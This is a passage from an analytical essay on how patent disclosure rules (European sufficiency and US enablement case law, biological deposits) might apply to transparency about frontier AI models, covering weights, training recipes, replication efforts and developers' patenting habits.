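The board refused the application for lack of inventive step. Under European case law, a mathematical method counts towards inventiveness only if it contributes to a technical effect. Saving memory was not enough by itself, because anyone can save memory by using a smaller and worse model. Google argued that its small model would be as good as the large one, since the claim required outputs that "matched". The board read "matched" as the aim of the training, which a given small model might never achieve. Many of the smaller models covered by the claim would be considerably worse.

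The board then explained that, if it had accepted Google's reading, a skilled person would have had to find small models that really did match. Google had provided no example of a suitable pair, no performance results and no instructions for setting the temperature. Google replied that a skilled person could find a match with a few routine experiments. It also argued that patent law should not require specific details, because the field moved so fast that they would soon be out of date. The board thought there were too many possible designs, and their performance was too hard to predict, for a few routine experiments to be enough. It said the application "only sketches out an idea" that would take a separate research programme to implement across the whole claim.

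Ortlieb and colleagues present this as one of six decisions on sufficiency of disclosure. That overstates the role of sufficiency, since the board wrote that its decision did not rely on the Article 83 objection. The board's remarks still show why Google had a problem under either reading of the claim. On a broad reading, the method did not reliably work, and on a narrow one, Google had not taught readers how to make it work.

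### Three shorter European cases

In the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1191/19* (2022), the applicant wanted to predict which exercises would help a patient's brain recover, but gave no sample training data, no minimum number of patients and no structure for the networks. The board called the disclosure "more like an invitation to a research programme", a phrase that has since spread through European practice.

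In the EPO Boards of Appeal case *T 0606/21* (2023), the applicant trained a network on pairs of routes, pairing the route a self-driving car's software had predicted for another road user with the route that road user actually took. In use, the network was supposed to score a new prediction against the route the road user would probably take next. That route is not yet known when the network is used, and the application did not explain where it would come from.

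In *T 1539/20* (2022), an EPO Board of Appeal considered an application for software that monitors large computer systems. One step required working out how a system's parts fitted together, which the board compared to the thinking of a human systems engineer. The applicant said that "automated learning systems" could discover the necessary knowledge. The board called this a "vague hint" and noted that the applicant had not said what data to train them on.

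### The American appeals

The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, which hears appeals from US examiners, has been more willing to let applicants rely on standard machine learning. In *Ex parte Kirti* (2021), the claim included a model trained to decide whether a user belonged to a group. The examiner rejected the claim because the specification did not supply the algorithm. The board reversed the rejection because the applicant had described the training inputs, the desired output and how to use the model. The board said a skilled person could choose a neural network or a simpler statistical model, since the methods of training both were well known.

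*Ex parte Allen*, later the same year, reached the opposite result. The applicant claimed a system that scored a patient's medicines and decided which to remove from a list. According to Rao and Hopfinger, the applicant wrote in the specification that an expert might set the weights for the various scores, or that they "may be learned through a machine learning process, or the like", but did not explain how to produce or combine the scores. Because that scoring was the supposed invention, the applicant had to explain it. *Ex parte Buhrmann*, a 2020 decision that Bhattacharyya and colleagues discuss, had rejected a risk score for electronic transactions on much the same ground.

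Kirti and Allen both concerned written description, which requires applicants to show that the inventor possessed the invention. *Ex parte Lev* (2024) was about enablement, and it is harder on applicants. The invention used a generative adversarial network to detect anomalies in data. In such a network, one part produces artificial examples, another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The technique was well established, with more than 10,000 results on Google Scholar. The applicants argued that they needed to explain only their new way of manipulating the data.

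The board disagreed and upheld the rejection. The specification itself called the task "extremely complex", and it contained no working example. The examiner had drawn up a list of 18 missing details, which included:

- the loss functions, which measure a network's errors during training
- pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-ordinary language
- the layout of the architecture
- the parameters, weights or coefficients
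- the unlabelled data
- an analysis of whether training would settle down and remain stable

Rao and Hopfinger suggest using the list as a checklist of what US examiners may expect. The Wands factors call for an overall judgment, so the 18 items are probably not separate requirements. Weights, for instance, would matter much less if a reader of the application could easily train a working network.

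American practice still looks more lenient than European practice. The US patent office granted the counterparts of the trajectory and computer-monitoring applications that the European boards refused. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think one reason may be that US law attributes more creative ability to the imaginary reader. They cite only three such pairs, and the claims may differ between countries, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

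### What the offices now tell applicants

European examiners work from official Guidelines, which now include language from appeal decisions. Todd and Hall (2024), in *Updated EPO Guidelines on AI*, quote wording added in March 2024 that warns against describing "the mathematical methods and the training datasets" in too little detail to reproduce the promised effect across the claim. The office revised the passage for its 2026 edition, due to take effect on 1 April according to Mathys & Squire's *European Patent Office previews the 2026 Guidelines for Examination* (2026). According to Williams (2026), in *2026 EPO Guidelines*, the passage now stresses that a skilled person who follows the instructions must be able to repeat the stated results. The application must also make it "credible" that the invention achieves the purpose or effect in the claim.

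China and Japan have moved in a similar direction, according to Sterne Kessler's *Taking a Cue from the "Unpredictable Arts"*. After an appeal over an AI application, the Chinese patent office said that the specification must define what the data mean, give specifics of the model and describe how the applicant trained and optimised it. It reasoned that a model depends so heavily on its data that nobody can recreate the model without a clear description of the data. The Japanese office has published worked examples. It wants applicants to show a relationship between inputs and outputs that a network could learn, such as that people who smile tend to be happy, and to support this with test results.

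The United States has not settled whether to treat AI like computing, which its courts consider predictable, or like chemistry, which they consider unpredictable. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, urged the US patent office to treat AI like chemistry, because small changes to data or architecture can produce very different behaviour. The office took no firm position and referred examiners to the Wands factors. If it accepted the argument, AI applicants would have to write specifications more like the ones chemists already find useful.

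### Conventional steps and claimed novelty

In a 2018 statement that Hagel reproduces, the five largest patent offices (those of the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and China) agreed that an applicant whose contribution is an algorithm must disclose it. If the contribution lies in the use of data, the applicant may not have to disclose the algorithm. Applicants also may not have to explain what a skilled person can be expected to know. Roughly, they can leave out conventional steps and need only teach the novelty they claim.

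*Lev* and the furnace case show that this summary slightly understates what an applicant must disclose. Both applicants used well-known techniques, and both failed because a reader would not have known how to fit the technique to the task. An applicant therefore has to explain what is new and any other choice that a skilled person would probably get wrong without help.

What counts as conventional also changes. *Further Study on the Sufficiency of Disclosure (Part I)* (2022), from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, calls the skilled person in a fast-developing field a "moving target". An applicant in 2026 can leave out details that an applicant in 2015 had to explain, but only if people in the field generally know them. If only three laboratories know how to keep a very large training run stable, an applicant from one of them has to explain how when the claimed invention depends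 on it.

The law is less settled on how much effort and expense matter. The furnace board counted the considerable effort of each trial against the patent. In a case described in CMS's *Brevity versus giving away the crown jewels*, a board revoked a machine-learning patent because it gave no guidance on where to start and claimed far more than it taught. The board said the effort of each test was not what made the burden undue, but it declined to set general criteria. On that view, a clear recipe could be sufficient even if following it meant paying for an enormous training run.

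None of these cases was about a frontier model. Mondaq's *Review of EPO software decisions in 2025* found few interesting board decisions on AI that year, despite the impact of large language models. We can therefore only reason by analogy about how the law would treat a frontier model.

### A hypothetical claim

The following example is invented. A laboratory is training a frontier language model, and the run keeps suffering sudden jumps in error that force engineers to go back to an earlier point and start again. They trace the jumps to single layers whose weights change too much in one step, and find a way to prevent this. Assume that the method is new and not obvious, and that the laboratory files this claim:

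> A method of training a language model that has several layers, in which a computer, at each training step, (a) measures the size of the proposed change to each layer's weights, (b) divides it by the average size of that layer's recent changes, and (c) if the result exceeds a limit, shrinks the change to that layer until the result equals the limit.

If a layer's recent changes average 0.02 and the next proposed change is 0.10, the ratio is 5. With a limit of 3, the computer cuts the change to 0.06 and leaves the other layers alone.

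Going by the decisions above, the specification would have to include:

- **The calculation.** How to measure the size of a change, how many past steps go into the average and what to do at the start of training, when there are no past steps.
- **The limit.** At least one value that works, and a way of choosing it for other models. Google's silence about temperature is the warning here.
- **A reproducible example.** The architecture and size of one model, the kind of text used to train it, the other settings, and the number of jumps in error with and without the method. A small model and publicly available text might do.
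- **Some reason to expect success across the claim.** "A language model" could have a few million weights or a trillion. If the method works only above a certain size, the laboratory must tell readers how to recognise suitable models, or claim less.

The last item would cause the most trouble. Large models can fail in training in ways that small ones don't, so an examiner might doubt that a small example supports the whole claim. The laboratory could answer with a graph from its frontier run, which would make success at that scale credible while revealing very little about how the laboratory built the rest of the model.

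A laboratory that claims a training method in a patent application could lawfully leave out the frontier model's weights, because anyone who follows the method will produce weights of their own. For the same reason, the laboratory would not need to deposit a copy of the model, whereas inventors do deposit microorganisms that they cannot adequately describe in words.

The laboratory could also keep the data mixture secret. The method works on changes to the weights, whatever text caused them, so the text in the worked example would be enough. If the method worked only with certain mixtures, the laboratory would have to say which. It could also omit the rest of the training recipe, the computing used for the frontier run, the other remedies that failed, and the fact that its flagship product uses the method. The US best-mode rule would still require it to disclose any limit that its engineers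 preferred, though that requirement is weakly enforced.

Safety results would be irrelevant, because a reader can carry out the method without knowing whether the finished model will help someone make a weapon. Test results on dangerous requests would matter only if the laboratory claimed a method of making models refuse such requests, because the results would then be evidence that the invention worked.

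The laboratory's lawyers can control most of what it must disclose through the wording of the claim. They would have to describe the data mixture if they claimed it, and if they claimed every method of preventing jumps in error, *Amgen* would require them to explain enough for skilled readers to use the full range of those methods. A developer with a hundred secret techniques can also patent one and publish only what that patent requires.

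Patent law can require a good explanation of part of a neural network, and the European boards in particular have enforced that requirement. But the requirement applies to a claim, which the applicant writes. A transparency law has no such claim, so legislators who copied the words of section 112 or Article 83 into an AI statute would first have to decide what takes the place of "the invention". It could be the whole model, a list of its parts or the methods used to test it, and a skilled person would need different information to reproduce each one.

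## What a written description of a frontier model leaves out

If legislators require developers to describe the whole model, the description could let another laboratory rebuild the model, let outsiders predict what it will do, or explain why it behaves as it does. For a neural network, material that serves one of these purposes may be almost useless for another. A single description of a process for growing crystals can serve all three fairly well, because a reader who knows the cooling rate and the purity of the salt can grow the crystal, has a good idea of how it will turn out, and can look up the physics in a textbook.

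### Nearly five billion pages

The most exact description of a trained model is its weights, and some developers publish them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released those of its flagship in November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, which is roughly another word for weights. At two bytes each, a common format, they take up

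$$2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 5.6 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes} = 5.6 \text{ terabytes}.$$

One large hard disk can hold that much, but printing the whole model would take about 4.7 billion pages. In hexadecimal (base 16), each two-byte weight takes four characters and a space, so a page of 3,000 characters holds 600 weights. Printed on both sides, the pages would make a stack about 230 kilometres high. Looking at one page a second, day and night, would take almost 150 years.

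In one sense, pages listing all of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would leave nothing out. Anyone who loaded those weights into the right architecture would have a working copy of the model. Given the same text, the copy would assign every possible next word the same score as the original, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

A reader would still learn almost nothing from the printout, because a weight means nothing by itself. Consider a very small network with $n$ units between its inputs and its output:

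$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{n} v_k \, f\Big(\sum_i w_{ki}\, x_i\Big)$$

Each unit $k$ multiplies the inputs $x_i$ by its weights $w_{ki}$, adds up the results and applies a simple function $f$. The network then multiplies each unit's result by another weight, $v_k$, and adds up the products to get the output $y$. The order of terms in a sum makes no difference, so we can renumber the units without changing the output. We can number ten units in 3,628,800 ways, each giving a differently ordered list of weights for the same function. Two printouts of the weights could differ on every page and still describe the same behaviour, so comparing two models number by number is a poor way to decide whether one is a copy of the other.

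Even with the weights, it is hard to predict how a model will respond to a prompt. The usual way to find out is to run it. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 units of text, there are $10^{50}$ possible prompts ten units long, so testers can only try a sample and can't rule out a dangerous answer to a prompt nobody has tried. Publishing the weights does let outsiders choose their own sample instead of relying on the developer's tests.

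### What researchers can read from weights

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network's internal numbers are doing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a pattern of internal activity that stood for Texas and followed its influence to the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas pattern with one for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that it used the state as an intermediate step.

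The method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also relied on a simplified stand-in for the model, which missed part of the computation. An explanation of one answer may not apply to another. Researchers can find particular mechanisms and test them by interfering with them, but they cannot read a frontier model's weights and list everything it might do.

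Weights also contain no record of how the developer produced them. In November 2026, Ai2, a non-profit research institute, noted that researchers often get only a model's final weights, without the data, the code or the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Ai2 publishes all of these for its own models, and says this has helped outsiders find unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge, and trace where a model's reasoning came from. Ai2 is describing its own work, but some of these findings would be very hard to reach from final weights alone.

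Patent law does not require inventors to explain why their inventions work. In a 1911 case about rubber tyres, the US Supreme Court said that an inventor need not understand the scientific principles. A developer could therefore satisfy patent law's enablement rule without understanding why its model works. A statute that copied the rule would not produce the explanation many people want from AI transparency.

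### The same recipe, a different model

A training recipe is much easier to learn from than a list of weights. A skilled reader can see the purpose of each step and follow the recipe, but will end up with different weights.

Training normally starts from random numbers and takes the data in a random order. A developer can publish the seed, a number from which the software generates those random choices, but two runs with the same seed can still diverge because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 disappears in rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Thousands of chips working in parallel do not always add their results in the same order, and the small differences can grow over a long training run. Engineers can enforce a fixed order,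 but this usually slows training.

In *Clearing Opacity Through Machine Learning* (2021), the legal scholars Nicholson Price and Arti Rai accept that randomness may prevent perfect reproduction, but they expect fuller disclosure to make reproduction more likely.

How much the differences between a rebuilt model and the original matter depends on why someone is rebuilding it. They can be acceptable under patent law, since the European Patent Office does not require a worked example to be exactly repeatable. A company that wants a model to write software may not care which of two equally good models it gets. Someone investigating a particular model's safety has more reason to care. If a rebuilt model refuses to help make a weapon, that is only indirect evidence about the original, because the two may differ on the rare prompts where refusal matters most.

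### A model with nothing held back

In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code. By this test, Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model. Moonshot AI says in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that it made the model by giving an earlier one, Kimi K3, much more post-training across "hundreds of downstream domains". It describes that training too generally for another laboratory to repeat it.

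Ai2's Olmo family, which Lambert helped to build, shows how much a developer can publish. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The release included the full training data, code, checkpoints, training logs and a detailed technical report, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. Ai2's *Olmo 3* calls this package the "model flow".

On 30 November 2026 the institute added five smaller models, which it describes in *Introducing Olmicro*. They range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 trained all five with the same three-stage recipe:

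- **Pre-training** on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, or units of text.
- **Mid-training** on another 100 billion selected tokens.
- **Long-context training** on a further 100 billion, so that the models could handle long documents.

The release includes 1,707 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart. Pre-training the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight processors, so a university laboratory could repeat that run from start to finish. The largest model takes about a week on 16 such machines. An outsider can also run a test that needs less computing than a full run, by training from one checkpoint to the next and checking whether the result closely matches what Ai2 published.

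Ai2 scored the Olmicro models on benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions. The average rose from 27.4 for the smallest model to 56.5 for the largest. A trend line fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest one's score to within 0.3 points. This is some evidence that readers can use a good recipe to predict roughly how capable the next model will be, even though they can't predict its individual weights.

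However, an average score is much easier to predict than a particular behaviour. A model could match the forecast exactly and still give a dangerous answer that none of the benchmarks tested for. The prediction was also only for a model about twice the size of the next largest, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro has about a thousand times as many parameters as the biggest Olmicro model. A complete recipe for a model of that size would be useful to far fewer readers, because few could afford to follow it.

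### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

Most leading developers publish much less than Ai2, so attempts to rebuild DeepSeek-R1 are a more realistic test of replication. R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reasons at length before answering. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the model's weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that described the main training method.

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, for instance 1 if a mathematical result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then uses each answer's advantage over the group:

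$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

If one answer in four is right, the right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer has one of about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A competent programmer could implement this from a description.

The difficulty in replicating DeepSeek-R1 lay in the details beyond the formula. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication attempts, notes that DeepSeek had not released the training data or configurations for either the reinforcement learning or the supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Replicators had to choose their own questions, reward rules and settings, and find out by experiment which choices mattered. In an appendix to its paper, DeepSeek says it is releasing the data to the public "at xxx",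 with the placeholder standing in for an address. It adds that it attached the data during review, so referees could apparently examine material that readers of that version could not.

Outside groups still got surprisingly far. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes several of their projects. Open-R1, from the AI company Hugging Face, aimed to reproduce the whole training process and share its code and data. SimpleRL-Reason, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and TinyZero, from Berkeley, tried to get the same kind of reasoning from small models. OpenThinker-32B reportedly beat R1 on MATH500, a set of math problems, with 14% of the training data.

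In that last comparison, OpenThinker narrowly beat a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, not R1 itself. The full R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored about 97% on the same problems, while OpenThinker scored about 91%. None of the four projects rebuilt R1 at full size.

Some of these projects also used R1 itself. Open-R1's first stage trained a smaller model on reasoning that R1 had generated, and OpenThinker was trained on R1's answers too. The published weights let these groups generate a substitute for the data DeepSeek had withheld. OpenThinker's result is therefore better evidence of how easily others can imitate an open-weight model than of how well the paper explained how to build one. SimpleRL-Reason and TinyZero are better evidence of how well the paper explained this, though only at small scale.

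The technical half of premise 2 is probably true in the sense relevant to patent law. Ai2 has shown that a developer can describe a language model in enough detail for a skilled team to build an equivalent. DeepSeek omitted its data and settings, but nothing about neural networks forced it to. However, "equivalent" here means similar in general ability, and someone who rebuilds a model to that standard may still not know how the original will behave in a particular case, or why.

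### Complexity and secrecy

Price and Rai distinguish three reasons why a machine-learning model can be opaque even to experts. It may be complex, with more interdependent inputs than anyone can follow. It may be non-intuitive, so that experts can see which inputs it relies on but not why those inputs should matter. Or its developer may be keeping it secret.

One example of a non-intuitive model predicts how patients will respond to a drug, partly from what they eat for breakfast. The link may be incidental, perhaps because richer patients eat different breakfasts and also take their pills more regularly. It may also be causal, because grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme that helps the body process certain drugs. Researchers who have the training data can begin to tell these explanations apart, but they would have much less evidence with only the model's predictions.

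Secrecy is the only one of these causes that is always a deliberate choice, and Price and Rai think it is the one that policy can most easily change. DeepSeek's missing data is a case of secrecy. Publishing the data would have helped people rebuild R1, but would not have made R1's weights less complex.

Complexity can also protect a secret by making a model harder to reverse-engineer. Price and Rai describe an experiment in which researchers sent a few thousand queries to a fairly simple online model and used the answers to train a near-copy. In 2021, they reported doubts that this would work for more complex models. The projects that trained models on R1's answers suggest those doubts were partly misplaced, although imitating a model's skill at mathematics is easier than copying everything it does.

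Price and Rai argue that tests are less reassuring when people use a model in circumstances unlike those in its training data. A medical model trained on records from wealthy patients at one hospital may fail elsewhere, and knowing what went into it helps experts anticipate the problem. They are answering an objection they take seriously, that nobody needs to understand a model that has passed good tests. Doctors already prescribe many drugs whose workings are poorly understood, and scientists often cannot fully characterise the structure of a monoclonal antibody, a type of protein used as a drug. Price and Rai were writing mainly about medical prediction, but their argument seems at least as strong for a frontier model, which people use for purposes its developer never tested.

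In *Artificial Intelligence Inventions & Patent Disclosure*, the law professor Tabrez Ebrahim argues more broadly that AI "profoundly and fundamentally" challenges the theory behind patent disclosure. He is mostly concerned with inventions that people make using AI, rather than AI models as inventions.

In *Professor Tabrez Ebrahim on Artificial Intelligence Inventions* (2020), a summary of his article, Ebrahim describes two problems with patent disclosure when AI produces an invention. A patent examiner may not be able to tell that AI produced it. And even if the applicant discloses the AI tool, other people may be unable to repeat what it did. Ebrahim also worries that AI could generate large numbers of fictitious inventions that look workable and meet the disclosure rules on paper.

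The worry about repetition seems overstated for many of these inventions. If an AI system proposes a new drug molecule, the specification can give the structure and a way of making it, so a chemist can make the molecule without repeating the search that found it. As Ebrahim acknowledges, enablement concerns the result rather than the tool. His argument is stronger when the result is itself a trained network, because the inventor made the claimed invention through the process that is hard to repeat.

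### Depositing a microbe

Patent law has had to deal with inventions that words cannot adequately describe. Suppose a company discovers a microbe that makes a useful antibiotic. The company can describe the microbe's shape, colour and what it feeds on at length, but a reader may never find the same strain in nature.

In *In re Argoudelis* (1970), a written description alone could not let others reproduce the invention. The applicants had discovered two antibiotics made by a previously unknown strain of *Streptomyces* bacteria. Before filing, they sent a culture to a US Department of Agriculture collection. The patent office could access it while the application was pending, and the public could obtain samples once the patent issued. The examiner objected that the public could not get the strain on the filing date. The appeals court sided with the applicants. US applications then stayed secret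 until grant, so readers would be able to order the microbe as soon as they could read about it.

A deposit can also help show that the inventor possessed the invention. Price and Rai cite *Enzo Biochem v. Gen-Probe* (2002), in which the US appeals court for patents held that referring to a publicly deposited sample can satisfy the written description requirement.

Under the Budapest Treaty, in force since 1980, a single deposit of a biological sample counts in every member country, so inventors seeking protection in several countries don't have to make a separate deposit for each. The inventor sends the sample to a recognised collection, usually before filing. The collection checks that it is alive and issues a receipt with a reference number, which the inventor puts in the specification. The collection keeps the sample for at least 30 years, and for at least five years after the latest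 request for it. If the sample dies, the depositor has to replace it.

Countries differ somewhat on who may order a sample of the microbe and when. A European applicant can insist that samples go only to an independent expert until the patent is granted. In the United States, the inventor must lift nearly all restrictions on access to samples once the patent is granted. The specification must still explain how to grow and use the microbe.

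### Depositing a model

Price and Rai see a close parallel between trained models and biologics, which are drugs made by living cells. Two manufacturers with the same DNA sequence can get different proteins if they use different cells or growing conditions. In their comparison, the sequence corresponds to the learning algorithm and the cells to the training data. An inventor can patent such a product by defining it through the process that makes it. Price and Rai suggest that the US patent office could require such claims for complex machine-learning models. Applicants would describe the training in detail and deposit the data and the trained model where the public could get them.

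Price and Rai see several obstacles. The resulting patents would probably be narrow, because each would cover a model made in one particular way. The patent office has no general power to change what makes an invention patentable, though they think its existing deposit rules leave room for the change. The office has also not generally enforced the equivalent requirement for biologics, even though the precedent there is stronger.

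Ebrahim also proposes data deposits, along with incentives for inventors to disclose more. In the confidential version that Bonadio, Alonso and Tayal describe, an applicant would give the patent office "sanitised" training data, the weights or an executable black box (a program people can run without seeing inside it). Examiners or accredited auditors would test the material under a duty of confidence.

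Bonadio and colleagues describe another proposal that uses cryptography. The applicant would publish a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, for the model and its data. A zero-knowledge proof would then show that the hidden model, run on the hidden data, gives the claimed result. Bonadio and colleagues say that this would satisfy enablement and let a skilled reader reconstruct the invention. That can't be right if the reader gets only the proof, which could show that the secret model works without teaching anyone how to build it. The idea is promising for verification, though, because a hash deposited on the day of a safety test could later show whether an inspector was looking at exactly the same weights.

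### Would a deposit work?

The first difficulty is access. A microbiologist who orders a culture can grow more of it with fairly ordinary equipment, but running a frontier model takes a cluster of expensive processors. DeepSeek's example instructions for running R1 use 16 data-centre processors, and R1 has about a quarter as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Repeating the training from deposited data would take far more computing. A depository could reduce the cost to researchers by running the model itself and letting them send prompts, though they could then test only its behaviour and not examine its internal workings.

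Theft would be a more serious risk for models than for microbes. An inventor with a patent on the use of a microbe can sue a competitor who obtains a sample and uses it commercially, but a transparency law might require a deposit without giving the developer any comparable right. Someone who stole a weights file would also have the product of a very expensive training run, ready to use. A depository that held the weights of several frontier developers would therefore need security at least as good as the developers' own.

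A developer such as Moonshot, which has already published its weights, would lose little by depositing them. The public might benefit somewhat, because a depository could keep an old model for decades even if the company removed it from its download page.

Confidential deposits reduce the risk of theft but give up much of the patent bargain. In *Argoudelis*, the restrictions on the culture were due to end when the patent issued. If a model stays confidential indefinitely, only the examiner learns from it, not other inventors, so the deposit would work more like confidential access for a regulator than like publication.

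Depositing training data, unlike depositing a microbe, may also violate other people's rights, because the data can include medical records, private messages and copyrighted books. A developer that has such material may not have the right to let a public depository hand out copies. Price and Rai assume adequate privacy safeguards, though they acknowledge that health data can sometimes be traced to individuals. Removing names and other sensitive details helps, but anyone who trains on the cleaned data will get a somewhat different model. Publishing the weights can also expose private or copyrighted material, because models can memorise passages from their training data.

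Ai2 shows that a developer can release its data if it plans to from the start. A company that spent years assembling a private collection has less reason to do so. Mondaq notes that owners of valuable datasets may prefer to keep them as trade secrets and forgo the patent. Its alternative is to describe the categories and quantity of data well enough for readers to assemble their own set. Such a description would fit the European blood pressure decision, in which the board wanted to know what kind of data would work. It would be less helpful to someone investigating which documents caused a particular behaviour in a model.

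Models also change more often than deposited microbes. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a retrained version of Kimi K3, so a deposit of the earlier model would not show what the additional training did. Price and Rai think disclosures about machine learning should ideally continue for the life of a patent, but say Congress would have to authorise this and politics probably make the idea "a dead letter".

Researchers would not necessarily understand a deposited model either. The scientists who ordered the culture from Peoria did not need to know which genes made the antibiotics, as long as the bacteria produced them. Researchers with a deposited model could likewise run it, retrain it and measure what changed. They would still need interpretability methods to explain its behaviour, and would be more likely to succeed if the developer had also deposited the data and checkpoints.

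Except for a depository set up by a transparency law, these proposals would apply only to developers that sought a patent. The patent-based proposals would not require a laboratory that kept its model as a trade secret to deposit anything.

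## What frontier developers patent and what they keep secret

Patent law requires disclosure only from companies that seek patents, and some of the best-known AI developers seldom do. Premise 3 assumes that developers will accept disclosure voluntarily, as inventors do, or that governments can compel it. Developers' patent filings directly test the first possibility, because any developer can already publish an invention in return for exclusive rights.

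### Who files

*AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), a release from the patent-data company IFI CLAIMS, reports that Samsung had 682 US applications for AI patents in 2025, Google 671 and Microsoft 585. OpenAI had 27, Anthropic 7 and Alibaba 4. IFI CLAIMS found no AI patents or applications from DeepSeek or xAI. The worldwide figures in IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* are only slightly higher, at 35 for OpenAI and 8 for Anthropic.

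Google is much older and larger than OpenAI and has more products to protect, which explains some of the gap. The subject matter of OpenAI's patents is more informative. WIPO finds that they cover product features such as image generation, code generation and text editing, rather than the architecture of its models. It infers that OpenAI still relies mainly on trade secrets and on moving quickly.

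All these counts are out of date because of the 18-month publication delay. An ordinary application filed in June 2025 would not become public until December 2026, so IFI CLAIMS could not have counted it in a report released in July. Its 2025 figures probably cover applications published that year, most of which companies would have filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024. That was before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what developers have tried to patent in reasoning models. They also omit pending US applications whose owners opted out of early publication.

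The delay can make a company's patenting look sudden. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, became the largest holder of generative AI patents in WIPO's data, with 2,985 patent families (groups of filings on the same invention). It filed nearly all of them in 2023, and they became public in 2025. SoftBank is not known for building frontier models, so patent counts, including DeepSeek's zero, don't show whether a company is at the frontier.

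### The transformer, in a patent and in a paper

Google has patented the transformer, the neural network design behind almost all large language models. Eight Google researchers described it in a patent, *Attention-based sequence transduction neural networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020, US number 10,719,764), and in a scientific paper, *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017).

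Both documents explain the central mechanism, called attention, which lets a network draw on other words when it processes each word. From each word the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with the keys of the other words, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. The paper writes this as

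$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of each key. Suppose the keys have 64 numbers and a query scores 16 against one word and 0 against another. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives 2 and 0, which the softmax function turns into weights of about 88% and 12%. The patent has no such formula, but describes the same steps in words well enough for a programmer to implement them.

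The two documents differ much more on how to build and train a particular model:

| Detail | Patent | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Full description in words | Formula and description |
| Encoding of word order | Formula | Same formula |
| Number of layers | "N", with no value | 6 in each half of the network |
| Attention calculations run in parallel | "h", with no value | 8, or 16 in the larger model |
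| Optimizer, which adjusts the weights | A conventional one, such as Adam | Adam, with all three settings |
| Learning-rate schedule | None | Formula with 4,000 warm-up steps |
| Methods against overfitting | Two named, no settings | Settings for both |
| Training data | No dataset named | Two public translation datasets, with sizes |
| Hardware and time | Parallel training, in general terms | 8 Nvidia P100 chips, for 12 hours or 3.5 days |
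| Results | "State-of-the-art", with no scores | Translation scores, and tests of about 20 design variants |
| Code | None | Link to the training and evaluation code |

The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each training step. Vaswani and colleagues set it with

$$\text{rate} = d^{-0.5} \cdot \min\left(s^{-0.5},\; s \cdot w^{-1.5}\right)$$

where $d$ is the width of the model (512), $s$ is the step number and $w$ is the number of warm-up steps (4,000). The rate climbs to about 0.0007 at step 4,000, then falls to about 0.00014 by step 100,000. Someone with only the patent would have to find a workable schedule by experiment.

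The patent probably did not need to include these details. Its broadest claim covers a network that generates a sequence using a certain kind of attention, whatever the size of the network or its training data. The US patent office granted the patent, presumably because a skilled person in 2017 already knew how to train a network once they had the design. The patent also incorporates two earlier provisional applications by reference, and those may contain more detail.

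Google filed the first of those applications on 23 May 2017, and the paper came out on 12 June. Under the 18-month rule, the application would not have become public until about November 2018. For almost a year and a half, the public's main source on the transformer was a paper that no patent office had required. A well-equipped laboratory could repeat the work using the paper, the public datasets and the code.

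It is hard to tell how much the patent encouraged Google to publish the paper. Filing before publication protected Google's European rights, which fits Rantanen's argument about information shared outside the patent document. But researchers also publish to build a reputation, and companies let them publish partly to attract other researchers.

### What OpenAI has patented

OpenAI's early patents disclose much less about how to build a model. In August 2024, The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* reviewed the eleven US patents and applications that had become public that year, nine of them already granted. They covered ways of using language models to write and edit text, make images, write code, and work with other software.

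The IPKat, a blog on intellectual property, reproduces one of the claims in full. In the claim, a user gives the system instructions with an empty prompt, and a language model writes some text. The user gives new instructions, the model replaces part of the text, and the system uses the output to train the model further. The claim doesn't specify an architecture or a dataset. The IPKat notes that the rest of the patents describe architecture and training only broadly, which US law allows, since applicants need not include a model's code.

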